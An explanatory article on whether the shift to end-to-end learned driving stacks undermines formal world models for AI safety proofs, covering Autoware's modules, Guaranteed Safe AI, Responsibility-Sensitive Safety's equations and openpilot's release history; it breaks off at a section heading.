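# What end-to-end driving replaced: world models, planners or safety specifications

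## What are the parts of a driving stack, and what is the dispute about?

A driving stack is all the software between a vehicle's sensors and its steering, throttle and brakes. For most of the field's history, engineers built it as a modular stack, a chain of separate parts that pass data to each other in human-defined formats. Perception finds what is around the vehicle, prediction estimates where those things will go, planning picks a path and a speed, and control operates the steering and pedals. Since about 2023, several developers have replaced much of the hand-written code in that chain with neural networks trained "end to end".

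One research programme in AI safety aims to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within stated limits. Such a proof needs an explicit model of the system's surroundings. Some people argue that if hand-built driving software lost to learning, hand-built models for safety proofs will lose too. Whether the history of driving supports that inference depends on which parts of the stack learning replaced and which it left in place.

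### A car cuts in

Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second on a motorway when a car in the next lane starts moving into the gap ahead of it. Autoware is an open-source driving stack with public interface documents, so we can trace the event through the stack message by message.

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce images and point clouds. In Autoware's *Perception component design*, a detector first finds the car in the current frame. A tracker then gives it an ID and estimates its velocity, and another step keeps track of it if the detector briefly misses it. The prediction step then uses the shape of the lanes and the surroundings to estimate several paths the car might take and a probability for each. Autoware treats prediction as part of perception. Other descriptions, such as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026),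 treat it as a separate module that predicts several seconds ahead.

The result is a list of objects. Each entry in Autoware's list holds an ID, the probability that the object exists, its class, its position, speed and acceleration, its predicted paths and its shape. The class must be one of twelve that people chose in advance, including "car", "pedestrian", "hazard" and "unknown". For the car cutting in, the entry might give a 30% probability to a path that stays in the next lane and 70% to one that crosses into the vehicle's own lane.

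Planning takes that list along with a lane map, the vehicle's own motion, the state of the traffic lights, a grid that marks blind spots, and a set of raw obstacle points with no class or speed. The interface tables in Autoware's *Planning* show the plan becoming more detailed at each step. The route is a sequence of lane IDs. Behaviour planning turns it into a rough path with a maximum speed and a drivable area, and motion planning turns the path into a trajectory, a series of exact positions with a speed and an acceleration at each. In this example, the trajectory might keep the vehicle in its lane and slow it from 30 to 27 metres per second over three seconds, until the gap has opened again. A validator checks the trajectory before it is sent, and the planning modules publish the reason for slowing down.

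The control stage makes the vehicle follow the trajectory. The controllers described in Autoware's *Control* compute a target steering angle, speed and acceleration, and a separate converter turns their output into pedal commands for vehicles that need them. This stage also includes some checkers, such as automatic emergency braking, which read the object list and the raw obstacle points directly.

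The components of a modular driving stack can be learned rather than hand-written. Most of the detectors Autoware offers are neural networks, and one launch setting replaces the rule-based planning modules with a learned planner. According to Autoware's documentation, the planning component still has the same outputs after this change. A stack with learned perception and learned planning like this is still modular because its components exchange data in formats that people defined.

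Those interfaces let engineers inspect what passes between modules, find the one that failed, and replace it without changing the rest. But any information the format has no field for is lost. None of the fields in the object list above would hold a blinking indicator, let alone a driver glancing over her shoulder. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add that a perception module tuned for detection scores may improve in ways that hardly matter to planning, and that a prediction module may produce forecasts the planner cannot use.

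### What end-to-end training changes

Write the perception network as a function $f$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, which turns sensor data $x$ into a scene description $s$. Write the planner as a function $g$ with adjustable numbers $\phi$, which turns $s$ into a trajectory $\tau$. In a modular stack one team tunes $\theta$ until $s$ matches objects that people have labelled, and another team tunes $\phi$, or writes $g$ by hand. In end-to-end training there is an error $L$ on the final trajectory, for instance its distance from what a human driver did in the same place, and that error adjusts both sets of numbers. For the perception network the adjustment follows from the chain rule:

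$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau}\cdot\frac{\partial \tau}{\partial s}\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta}$$

The left-hand side is the gradient, which measures how much the driving error would change if one slightly changed each number in the perception network. The middle factor causes a problem when the planner is hand-written. The output of a rule such as "brake at a fixed rate if the gap is under 20 metres" jumps at 20 metres and is flat on either side, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and perception gets no useful error signal. Engineers can keep hand-designed structure if it is smooth enough to differentiate. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes "modular end-to-end" systems, such as the research models MP3, UniAD and DiffStack, that keep perception, prediction and planning as recognisable stages and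 train them under one shared objective.

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Dragomir Anguelov, who heads AI foundations at the robotaxi company Waymo, considers "end-to-end" a training strategy that does not specify an architecture. "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end," he said in an interview. End-to-end training changes the data that passes between the modules. A programmer no longer decides that a vehicle's entry should hold its type, speed and turn signal. Training instead produces a string of numbers for each object, which encodes whatever information helped the driving.

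In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems brings risks. Waymo's own network is end-to-end in Anguelov's sense, so the warning is about relying on a single system. The companies disagree about how many large components a driving system should have and what should surround them, and Anguelov said there was no consensus yet on whether the right number is one.

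The meaning of "end-to-end" has also changed. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) contrasted modular and end-to-end systems as the two main approaches, and described the end-to-end kind as treating the whole pipeline as one learning task. That fitted early systems, which went straight from a camera image to a steering angle. Guan and colleagues call the term overloaded and define a system as end-to-end if it learns as a whole towards a final driving action or plan. Their definition deliberately includes networks with readable internal stages. It suits current systems better, but it also means that calling a system end-to-end does not specify which structure the developer removed.

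### Three things called a "world model"

A second term causes more trouble, because people on both sides of the argument about formal models use it for different objects.

Inside the car, "world model" can mean the vehicle's running estimate of what is around it and how those things will move. Guo (2020), a University of Pennsylvania student thesis on driving architecture, lists a "World Model" among the stack's functional components, alongside a separate safety system. "Scene model" is a less confusing name. In the cut-in, the scene model is the object list with its predicted paths, plus the map and the blind-spot grid.

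In machine learning, "world model" more often means a learned simulator, a neural network that generates what would happen next. Developers want one because the traffic in a recording can't react to what the learned driver does. Guan and colleagues explain that a driver trained only to copy human recordings will at some point drift from what the human did, enter situations that are rare in its training data, and compound its errors. In a simulator, a car cutting in can respond to the learned driver's braking, so the driver faces the results of its own choices. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats a realistic closed-loop simulator of this kind as a necessary complement to the driver. The boundary between the simulator and the scene model is a little blurred, since some research planners run a small generator on board to compare candidate trajectories by their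 predicted outcomes.

A formal world model is an explicit mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings, written so that someone can use it to prove a safety claim about the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around such a model, a safety specification and a verifier. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof or something weaker, such as a bound on the probability of failure.

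In a toy version for the cut-in, the world model is a pair of equations of motion. The vehicle's own acceleration is whatever its software commands, within physical limits, and the other car's acceleration may take any value in a stated range. The specification is that the gap between the two vehicles never reaches zero. The verifier determines whether a planned trajectory keeps the gap positive for every motion the model permits. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the formal rules for not causing a collision that Mobileye published in 2017, offers roughly this kind of material for real roads.

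Dalrymple and colleagues argue that without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between inputs and outputs. It could check "brakes whenever the measured gap is under 20 metres", but "does not hit the car" is a claim about an outcome, and checking it requires some account of how cars move.

That account does not have to be a good forecast. Nobody can model human behaviour both accurately and readably, so the proposal is to specify a set of possible behaviours and make the verifier check every one. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence by one of the paper's authors, calls the goal a sound over-approximation, meaning a model that may allow more than can really happen but leaves out nothing that can. If no car on the road can brake harder than 10 metres per second squared, a model that permits any braking from 0 to 10 is sound, however crude. A model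 that assumes 3, because drivers usually brake about that hard, is unsound, even though it will be nearer the truth on most days. The wider the permitted range, however, the more cautiously the vehicle must drive to pass the check.

A proof also depends on the accuracy of the model it uses, and the paper gives a simple bound on the effect of modelling errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. At ten steps a second, an hour of driving has $n = 36{,}000$ steps. Even if $\epsilon$ is only one in a million, the guarantee for that hour falls to about 96.5%, which would be dreadful if the bound were tight.

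Where would such a model come from? Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- Level 0 has no world model, only assumptions buried in the training data.
- Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator, which is to say a learned simulator pressed into service as the model for the proof.
- Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of causal models that people can test against models of their own.
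- Level 3 is a set of causal models that human experts have audited in full, though machine learning may have helped to write them.
- Level 4 is a model formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical law.
- Level 5 again has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

They think engineers can build an adequate model by hand where the operating environment is known or controllable, and they cite existing work on controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars. They doubt that a handmade model will be adequate for systems that deal directly with human users or the world economy, and expect that model to be learned or generated in some other way. The AI under test can come from any source, and it can be a network that nobody can interpret.

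### The objection from driving

The general principle behind the objection comes from Rich Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he drew on seventy years of AI research to argue that general methods that exploit growing computation, above all search and learning, end up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge of the problem. He wrote that built-in knowledge helps at first, then stops helping and starts to obstruct progress, and he gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples.

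People who build driving systems apply the bitter lesson to their own work. George Hotz of the driver-assistance company comma.ai, writing as geohot (2024) in *Where the Bitter Lesson Ends*, makes fun of the idea of employing a "cone guy". He argues that humans learn about traffic cones from experience, so a driving codebase should contain no reference to them. He makes an exception for driving a train, which he thinks is simple enough to code and test by hand. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, gives several reasons for going end to end in a post reproduced in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, including that the interfaces between perception, prediction and planning are ill-defined and that human values are easier to learn from data than to write down. He also says the approach is consistent with the bitter lesson.

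Neither Sutton nor Hotz discusses safety proofs. The defenders of formal models, for their part, know the complaint that nobody can get a good enough world model, which stands near the top of the list in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, but that list does not mention the bitter lesson. So the objection has to be put together from pieces:

1. Hand-engineered driving software lost to learning.
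2. Formal world models are hand-engineered.
3. Therefore formal world models will lose to learning too.

Sutton's argument applies directly to a pair of equations for two cars on a road. He tells researchers to stop building in, among other things, simple ways of thinking about space, objects and multiple agents, and the equations contain all three.

Premise 1, however, does not specify which component end-to-end driving replaced. In the cut-in example, hand-written code could be in the detector, the format of the object list, the prediction step, the planner or the controller, and developers have also written simulators by hand. Premise 2 connects with premise 1 only if "hand-engineered" means the same thing in both, which depends on which of these end-to-end driving replaced. If it replaced the planner's rules, the premises connect only if a formal world model is hand-engineered in the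 same sense as a rule about traffic cones. If it replaced the prediction code or the simulators, the likeness to a formal world model is closer, because those also describe how the world moves.

The step to the conclusion also depends on what each component does, because it treats a defeat at one job as a defeat at another. A planner picks a trajectory, while a formal world model sets limits on what can happen once the vehicle follows it.

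## What does Responsibility-Sensitive Safety supply?

RSS is an attempt to write down such limits for road traffic. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers, started from five rules that most drivers would recognise: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, wait for others to give you right of way, be careful where you can't see far, and prevent a crash if you can do so without causing another. Its researchers turned these rules into inequalities about positions, speeds and accelerations, so that a computer can check them.

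RSS starts from the legal idea of a duty of care, under which a driver must take reasonable care and may assume that other people's behaviour stays within reasonable limits too. It defines "reasonable" mathematically. None of its five rules requires a car never to be in an accident, because no car could comply without staying parked. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides, has nowhere to go if one of them drives into it.

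### The gap to the car in front

Two cars are driving in the same lane and direction, the rear one at speed $v_r$ and the front one at $v_f$. How far apart must they be for the rear car to stop in time, whatever the front car does?

"Whatever" needs a limit, so suppose the front car never brakes harder than $b_{\max}$. The rear car takes up to $\rho$ seconds to respond. During that time it may even be speeding up, at a rate of at most $a$. After that it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder until it stops. In the worst case the front car brakes at the full $b_{\max}$ and the rear car is as slow and as unlucky as these limits permit. Four distances then matter:

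- $v_r\rho$ is the distance the rear car covers during the response time at its present speed.
- $\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ is the extra distance it covers because it is accelerating. Its speed is now $v_r + a\rho$.
- $\dfrac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}$ is its braking distance from that higher speed.
- $\dfrac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$ is the front car's braking distance. This one counts in the rear car's favour, because the front car moves on while it stops.

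The safe distance is the sum of the first three minus the last:

$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

The maximum with zero covers the case where the front car is so fast that the expression turns negative. The subscripts indicate that the rear car must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder, and the front car must brake no harder than $b_{\max}$.

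Suppose both cars drive at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour), with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ metres per second squared. The rear car covers 12.5 metres while it responds and another 0.25 because it speeds up to 26 metres per second. It then needs $26^2/8 = 84.5$ metres to stop, for a total of 97.25. The front car stops in $25^2/16 = 39.1$ metres. The required gap is the difference, 58.2 metres, or about 2.3 seconds of driving at 25 metres per second.

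With the speeds, the response time and $a$ held fixed, the two braking rates change the result a good deal:

| Rear car brakes at least at (m/s²) | Front car brakes at most at (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 58.2 |
| 6 | 8 | 30.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 66.0 |
| 4 | no limit | 97.3 |

If the follower can brake harder, the gap it needs nearly halves. But suppose a follower keeps 58.2 metres because its engineers set $b_{\max}$ to 8 metres per second squared, and the car ahead then brakes at 10. The follower needed 66.0 metres. If it makes full use of its response time and then brakes at only 4, it hits the stationary car at about 8 metres per second.

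The follower can't know how hard the car ahead can brake, so RSS lets it assume a limit, $b_{\max}$, that the other car could physically exceed. Choosing a higher limit makes it rarer for the car ahead to brake harder than assumed, but it also makes driving more cautious. With no limit, the follower has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic stops flowing normally. Mobileye's researchers wanted regulators to set the values. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives an example set taken from a calibration study on recorded driving. It differs from the values above only in its response time of 0.3 seconds, which reduces the gap to 50.4 metres.

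The formula also depends on $b_{\min}$ being smaller than $b_{\max}$. It compares the cars' positions after both have stopped, but if the follower brakes harder, they may be closest before then. For example, with no response time, a follower travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared stops in 56.25 metres. A front car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared stops in 50 metres, so the formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 metres. But after 2.5 seconds, when both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, the follower has gained 12.5 metres, so a follower that started 6.25 metres behind would already have hit the front car.

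### Cut-ins, junctions and people behind parked cars

The sideways rule has the same shape. A car that is drifting towards its neighbour at speed $u$ may accelerate sideways at up to $a_{lat}$ during the response time and must then brake sideways at $b_{lat}$ or more. It can still cover

$$D(u) = u\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{lat}\rho^2 + \frac{(u+a_{lat}\rho)^2}{2b_{lat}}$$

For two cars drifting towards each other at speeds $u_1$ and $u_2$, the safe sideways distance is $D(u_1) + D(u_2) + \mu$, where $\mu$ is a small margin for wobble in the cars' paths. With illustrative values of 0.5 for $a_{lat}$, 1 for $b_{lat}$ and 10 centimetres for $\mu$, the safe distance between a car that keeps straight and a neighbour drifting towards it at 1 metre per second is about 1.5 metres.

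Cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, so a situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars in the same lane are already too close sideways, so if the gap between them becomes too short, the rear car must brake after a response time in which it may accelerate at no more than $a$. If cars are side by side, they are already too close lengthways, so each must stop moving towards the other if they start to converge.

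If a car doing 27 metres per second starts to cross the lane line 40 metres ahead of an automated vehicle travelling at 30, the lengthways gap is already unsafe, because the safe following distance on the parameters above is 89.8 metres. The sideways gap then becomes unsafe as the car drifts over, so the basic proper response is a sideways one. The other car must stop drifting, and the automated vehicle must not drift towards it. This part of RSS does not yet require the automated vehicle to brake, so a plan that slows it to 27 does more than is required.

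If the other car keeps coming, the fifth rule requires the automated vehicle to take an evasive manoeuvre, provided one exists that avoids the collision, restores a safe distance and breaks none of the vehicle's duties to anyone else. The vehicle judges whether a manoeuvre would work by extrapolating the other car's present speed and acceleration.

At a junction, each driver sees cross traffic approaching fast from the side, so without an order of priority everyone would have to brake for everyone. RSS ranks the routes through a junction, and traffic lights can change the ranking. A car on the lower-ranked route must be able to stop before it enters the higher-ranked one, and then the car with priority may drive on normally. Two cars are also safe with respect to each other if one is ahead and the other can brake behind it, or if the periods in which they could reach the crossing point don't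 overlap. A driver with a green light must still stop, if there is room, for a car that faces a red light but is stuck in the middle of the junction.

Limited visibility is harder, because a hidden car could be going at any speed. A driver merging from behind a building could never go if she had to allow for every speed, since for any approach there is some speed at which an unseen car would make the merge dangerous. RSS caps the speeds she has to allow for, depending on the place and on who has priority. She may also assume that the road users she can see are behaving properly towards the ones she can't. Otherwise every motorway driver would have to allow for a stationary car hidden just in front of the one she is following. At 30 metres per second, with braking at 10 metres per second squared, that alone would require a gap of 45 metres.

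This second assumption has the odd result that RSS holds no one clearly responsible for some crashes. For example, a car might swerve at the last moment around a stopped vehicle, and the car behind, which had no chance to see the stopped vehicle, might hit it. The driver who swerved behaved improperly but wasn't in the collision, and the driver who crashed was entitled to assume that nothing was there.

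RSS applies the same method to pedestrians with different numbers. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, and one who is standing still might set off in any direction. If she takes half a second to respond and can speed up and slow down at 2 metres per second squared, she can cover 50 centimetres, so a car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her. At a traffic light, however, a driver with a green light may assume that a pedestrian waiting on the pavement at a red light will stay there. If she steps out while the car can still stop, it must stop. If she steps out later than that and the car hits her, the driver isn't responsible.

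### The argument from one safe moment to the next

Why should following these rules prevent collisions? The proof for a single lane is an induction over time.

A car that obeys RSS doesn't set off until the gap ahead is safe, and no collision happens while the gap stays safe. If the gap becomes too short, there is a first moment when it does, and just before that moment it was still safe. By the definition of a safe distance, a car that now makes the proper response will stop without touching the front car, even if the front car brakes as hard as $b_{\max}$ allows. So no collision can happen during the response. The response ends when the gap is safe again or when the car has stopped, and a stopped car must wait for a safe gap before it moves. Either way, the next stretch of driving begins with a safe gap, so the same argument applies.

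Several things have to hold for this to work:

- The follower's measurements of the gap and both speeds are correct.
- Its brakes deliver $b_{\min}$ within $\rho$ seconds, on this road and in this weather.
- The front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$ and doesn't roll backwards.
- $b_{\min}$ is smaller than $b_{\max}$.

When many cars are nearby, the vehicle works out its duty to each one separately. On a single lane, each duty limits its acceleration, and the vehicle satisfies them all by keeping to the lowest limit. This works partly because RSS's definitions don't require a car to speed up when another closes in from behind. Such a requirement could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front, and the proof would fail.

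Mobileye's researchers extended the argument to several lanes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. In its general form, no collisions occur if every road user makes the proper response. A single car in mixed traffic has a weaker guarantee, that it won't be responsible for a collision. This is true by definition, because RSS defines a responsible party as one that failed to make the proper response. The substantial result is that, when everyone can see everyone else, two road users cannot collide unless at least one of them broke the rules.

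### "Have" accidents or "cause" them?

In 2024 this difference became the subject of a public argument. David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, posted *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work. He wanted to give a concrete example to people who doubt that formal guarantees can apply to the physical world, and said he was not defending provable safety for AI in general. His blueprint has three layers. The bottom layer is a computer with a formally verified operating-system kernel. In the middle layer, engineers establish failure rates for the sensors, as they already do for other hardware. The top layer is a proof that the car does only what RSS allows, provided the sensor data are right.

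The trouble came from Manheim's original statement that, if other cars follow the law or all cars obey the rules, cars that follow RSS will only "have" accidents when their sensors are incorrect.

One commenter called this a total misrepresentation. The commenter objected that the road might be too slippery for the car's estimate of its braking distance, that the software might misread the road layout even if the sensors work perfectly, and that an obstruction might force cars off the carriageway for a few metres. The commenter also wrote that RSS didn't even mention pedestrians. Manheim replied that Mobileye's paper does cover them. The commenter conceded this but thought the treatment extremely cursory, since it amounts to assuming that pedestrians follow RSS too.

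The commenter had overlooked a section of the paper but was largely right about its substance. The 50-centimetre circle is the distance a pedestrian covers if she stops again almost at once, which a child chasing a ball won't do. The objection about slippery roads holds in some cases but not others. If the whole road is so icy that neither car can brake at more than 3 metres per second squared, two cars travelling at 25 metres per second need a gap of only 21.3 metres, because the front car slides on as well. The 58.2 metres they were keeping is ample. But if the follower can brake at only 3 and the front car, on better tyres, at 8, the follower needs 86.4 metres. To stop for a stationary obstacle, it needs 125.4 metres rather than the assumed 97.3. RSS allows different parameters for rain, ice and snow, but the car needs a way to determine which ones apply.

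The commenter also objected that RSS proves the absence of accidents only for a toy world, while the whole dispute over provably safe AI is about getting from the toy world to the real one. Manheim agreed that this step is extremely difficult, but said his claim was about what a car must do not to cause accidents. The commenter replied that the post had said "have" accidents, not "cause" them, and that it had been about proving certain outcomes impossible. He added that neither of them cared about responsibility for its own sake.

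Manheim conceded the wording and changed "have" to "cause". He also added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out away from a crossing, other illegal acts and acts of God, and restated the claim as one about a low probability. A claim about which accidents a car will cause depends on a definition of causing, which RSS provides, whereas a claim about which accidents it will have is about outcomes and is false if any of the listed conditions fails.

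Manheim still thought the critic was asking for the wrong thing. If a system is safe only when no harm can occur in any situation that involves it, he argued, the only safe AI is one powerful enough to control everything. People call a driver safe when she drives responsibly, even though somebody else may hit her.

Another commenter doubted that anyone can say who causes an accident. If a saboteur pours oil on the road, the saboteur is the cause. It is less clear whether the lorry driver is the cause if a lorry tips over and spills the oil, or whether the city is if the road is icy because it was slow to salt it. People dispute such cases in court, and the RSS equations have no term for when a city salts its roads.

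The most useful suggestion came from the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, who proposed that people speak of "provable safety modulo assumptions", state the assumptions, and measure progress by how far they can shrink them. He argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a perfect account of what one doesn't know, including about dogs, kangaroos and new kinds of scooter. Manheim agreed and added "modulo assumptions" to the title of his post.

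### A specification with some physics in it

Of the ingredients of a safety proof, RSS supplies both a specification and some account of how the world behaves.

Most of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety specifies how to assign blame. Its definitions of a dangerous situation, the proper response, priority at a junction and the duty to evade determine what road users owe each other. Measurement cannot show, for example, that traffic on the main road ought to have right of way.

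RSS also contains a small kinematic model for calculating how far a car travels during a response time of $\rho$ seconds followed by braking at a given rate. The model includes a change of coordinates that straightens curved lanes, and a rule for open spaces such as car parks, where cars move roughly along circular arcs. The model is school physics and would be the same in a country with different traffic laws.

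Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also assumes that other road users won't brake harder than $b_{\max}$, that they won't come out from behind a building above a certain speed, and that pedestrians waiting at a red light will stay on the pavement.

Logicians and computer scientists have since formalised RSS, and their work offers a way to test whether the specification and the kinematics really are separate. If they are, it should be possible to remove one and keep the other. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) removes the kinematics. It restates RSS in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. The formalisation deliberately does not depend on the equations that govern the cars' motion, so its conclusions hold whatever those equations are. It is enough to work out what the rules imply and whether they are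 consistent, but it could not yield a figure like 58.2 metres, and without some account of motion nobody could use it to prove that two cars stay apart.

To get that proof, researchers have to put the physics back. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes RSS as a hybrid system, which combines the driver's discrete choices with continuous motion, and uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars do not collide in the lengthways direction. It also derives monitors from the formal model to check whether cars in a simulation move as the model permits. If a simulated car brakes harder than the model allows, the model is wrong as a description of the world. The same kind of check could not show that a rule is wrong, because a car can break a rule without there being any fault in it.

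A logic called dFHL puts the two ingredients side by side. It extends Floyd–Hoare logic, a standard method for proving programs correct, with differential equations. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) writes its statements in the form

$$[P]\;\alpha\;[Q] : S$$

This means that if $P$ is true when the program $\alpha$ starts, then $\alpha$ finishes, $Q$ is true at the end, and $S$ holds throughout. For RSS, $P$ is a condition such as a sufficient gap, $\alpha$ is the proper response, and $S$ is the absence of collisions. The specification is split between the choice of response and $S$. The program $\alpha$ also includes the differential equations, because whether a response is safe depends on how cars move while carrying it out.

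The assumptions about other road users are harder to separate from the specification. Hasuo, a logician at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, defines an RSS rule as a condition that can be checked from present positions and speeds alone, paired with a proper response that keeps the car safe if it starts while the condition holds. The response must provably avoid a collision if other vehicles act responsibly, and it must itself be responsible so that other vehicles can rely on it. The same five principles therefore serve both as assumptions about other vehicles and as duties for one's own car. For example, a car assumes that the vehicle ahead won't brake harder than $b_{\max}$, and must keep to the same limit when another vehicle is behind it.

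The two tests also differ in how much of each can be proved mathematically. Hasuo proves mathematically that no collisions occur under the same-lane rule, but he offers what he calls an informal argument for responsibility because the principles have no formal definition. "Recklessly", for example, needs a separate translation into mathematics for each traffic situation.

Separating out the assumptions can still be useful in practice. The IEEE 2846 standard covers the assumptions that safety models for automated driving make about other road users. Hasuo singles it out among the standardisation efforts where people have advocated using RSS. Engineers who disagree about the proper response could in principle still agree on how hard a car ahead may brake, and a regulator could revise that number without changing the physics.

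RSS also lacks much of what a driving stack needs, including perception. Its formula takes $v_f$ as given, and Hasuo lists errors in measuring positions and recognising objects, many of them from neural networks, among the problems that still need work.

RSS also does not forecast what other people are likely to do. The closest it comes is the evasive rule, which crudely extrapolates present motion. Everywhere else it uses limits on possible behaviour, so it requires the same gap behind a car that will almost certainly keep its speed as behind one whose driver is reaching for a phone. Hasuo would like a version that accounts for intentions, since a flashing indicator should change other drivers' responsibilities.

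RSS doesn't choose a route or a manoeuvre either. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) uses the example of a car that has to pull over and stop at a set place on the hard shoulder. The car must keep the distances that RSS prescribes, but it could obey every rule and still drive past the stopping place. An extension called goal-aware RSS divides the task into stages, one for each lane change and one for the stop, and works backwards from the stop to find what must be true at the start of each stage.

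RSS is incomplete even within its own scope, because each kind of situation needs its own rule and proof. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) uses dFHL for rules at intersections, where there is more to prove than on a single lane. Hasuo thinks a comprehensive set of rules would take an enormous effort, though each rule needs to be proved only once. He adds that it is hard to prove that a whole driving system complies, because so much of it is numerical optimisation and machine learning. To enforce the rules, he prefers to have a simpler component monitor the complex driving system and take over when a condition is about to fail.

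RSS is therefore chiefly a specification. Its formal world model consists of a few equations of motion and a few limits, and covers only as much of the world as the specification needs. It covers what other road users may do if they behave reasonably. It is not a sound over-approximation of what cars can physically do, since the car ahead may be able to brake harder than $b_{\max}$. The proof therefore gives no protection against a driver who brakes at 10 metres per second squared when $b_{\max}$ is 8. In that crash the follower hits the car in front at 8 metres per second, and under RSS the car in front is responsible.

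## Which code did developers remove when they went end to end?

If the move to end-to-end driving had replaced anything like the RSS rules, or the equations of motion behind them, there should be evidence in the deleted code. Most companies keep their code private, so outsiders rely on talks, interviews and blog posts. The main exception is openpilot, a driver-assistance system from George Hotz's company comma.ai. It runs on a small device that owners fit to their cars. The device steers and controls the speed, but the driver must stay ready to take over. The software is public, and comma.ai has been replacing its hand-written parts one at a time since 2021.

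### openpilot, release by release

In openpilot, comma.ai first removed the code that located painted lane lines and used them to decide where to steer. According to the timeline in its release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, the company began shipping end-to-end models in 2021 that used no lane lines or other hand-coded features. The network predicted where a human driver would go, and openpilot steered there. comma.ai initially offered these models as an option and later made them the default.

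The developers removed the rule that used the lane detector but kept the detector. In version 0.11 the network still outputs lane lines, road edges and information about the car ahead. Apart from a fallback for the car ahead, these outputs only feed the driver's display.

Learned speed control followed in 2022 with *openpilot 0.9.0*, which added an optional Experimental mode. In this mode the car drives at the speed the network predicts a human would choose. It slows for bends and stops at red lights and stop signs, although comma.ai never explicitly programmed the network to handle either. The company warned users to expect frequent mistakes. It also kept two hand-written limits: the driver's set speed, which became a ceiling, and the existing rule for following the car ahead. The standard mode, called Chill, kept its old speed control.

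In both modes, hand-written code still ran between the network and the controls. The network predicted where a human driver would be, which was often not where the car was. If the car had drifted 40 centimetres to the right of the lane centre, the network still predicted a position roughly in the centre. The car could not move there instantly, so openpilot used model predictive control (MPC) to get it from its actual position to the predicted one.

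MPC is a standard engineering method that predates the current wave of machine learning. The engineer writes down equations for how the vehicle moves, limits on what it can do, and a cost that measures how bad a given path is. Many times a second, the software searches for the sequence of commands over the next few seconds that has the lowest cost. It carries out the first command and then solves the whole problem again from wherever the car has got to. A simplified version for steering might be

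$$\min_{j_0,\dots,j_{N-1}}\;\sum_{k=1}^{N}(y_k-y_k^*)^2\;+\;w\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}j_k^2$$

Here $y_k$ is the car's sideways position at step $k$, and $y_k^*$ is the position the network predicted for a human driver. The jerk $j_k$ is the rate at which the sideways acceleration changes. The jerks determine the accelerations, then the speeds, then the positions, through the equations of motion. The first sum penalises distance from the predicted human path, and the second penalises sudden movements.

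Developers have to choose the weight $w$. The smoothest possible 40-centimetre shift that starts and ends with no sideways motion has a peak acceleration of about 2.3 metres per second squared if the car completes it in one second, and about 0.6 if it takes two. A small $w$ produces the faster correction, which passengers notice, and a large $w$ leaves the car off-centre for longer. In the notes for *openpilot 0.10*, comma.ai recalls that its MPC needed careful tuning to be "just the right amount of aggressive".

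The company removed MPC from steering in two steps. It first took MPC out of the car but kept it on the training computers, where it calculated the actions that the network had to learn. Version 0.10, released in August 2025, removed it from training too, and also removed MPC from speed control in Experimental mode, both in the car and in training. A learned world model replaced it. During training, this model has access to what happened later in the recorded drive and supplies a path from the car's current position to where the human went. The driving network learns to produce such a path directly, so its output needs no later correction.

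Of these deletions, comma.ai's removal of its MPC planner comes closest to removing a formal world model. An MPC planner needs an explicit account of how the vehicle moves, and comma.ai replaced that account with a learned one, so a sceptic about formal models can fairly count it as an example. But the planner used its equations to find one comfortable path, and if they were slightly off, the next solution a fraction of a second later would correct the error. A safety proof uses equations of motion to rule out a collision on every path the model permits. The MPC planner didn't do that, and nobody at comma.ai claims that the learned replacement does.

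### The rule for the car ahead

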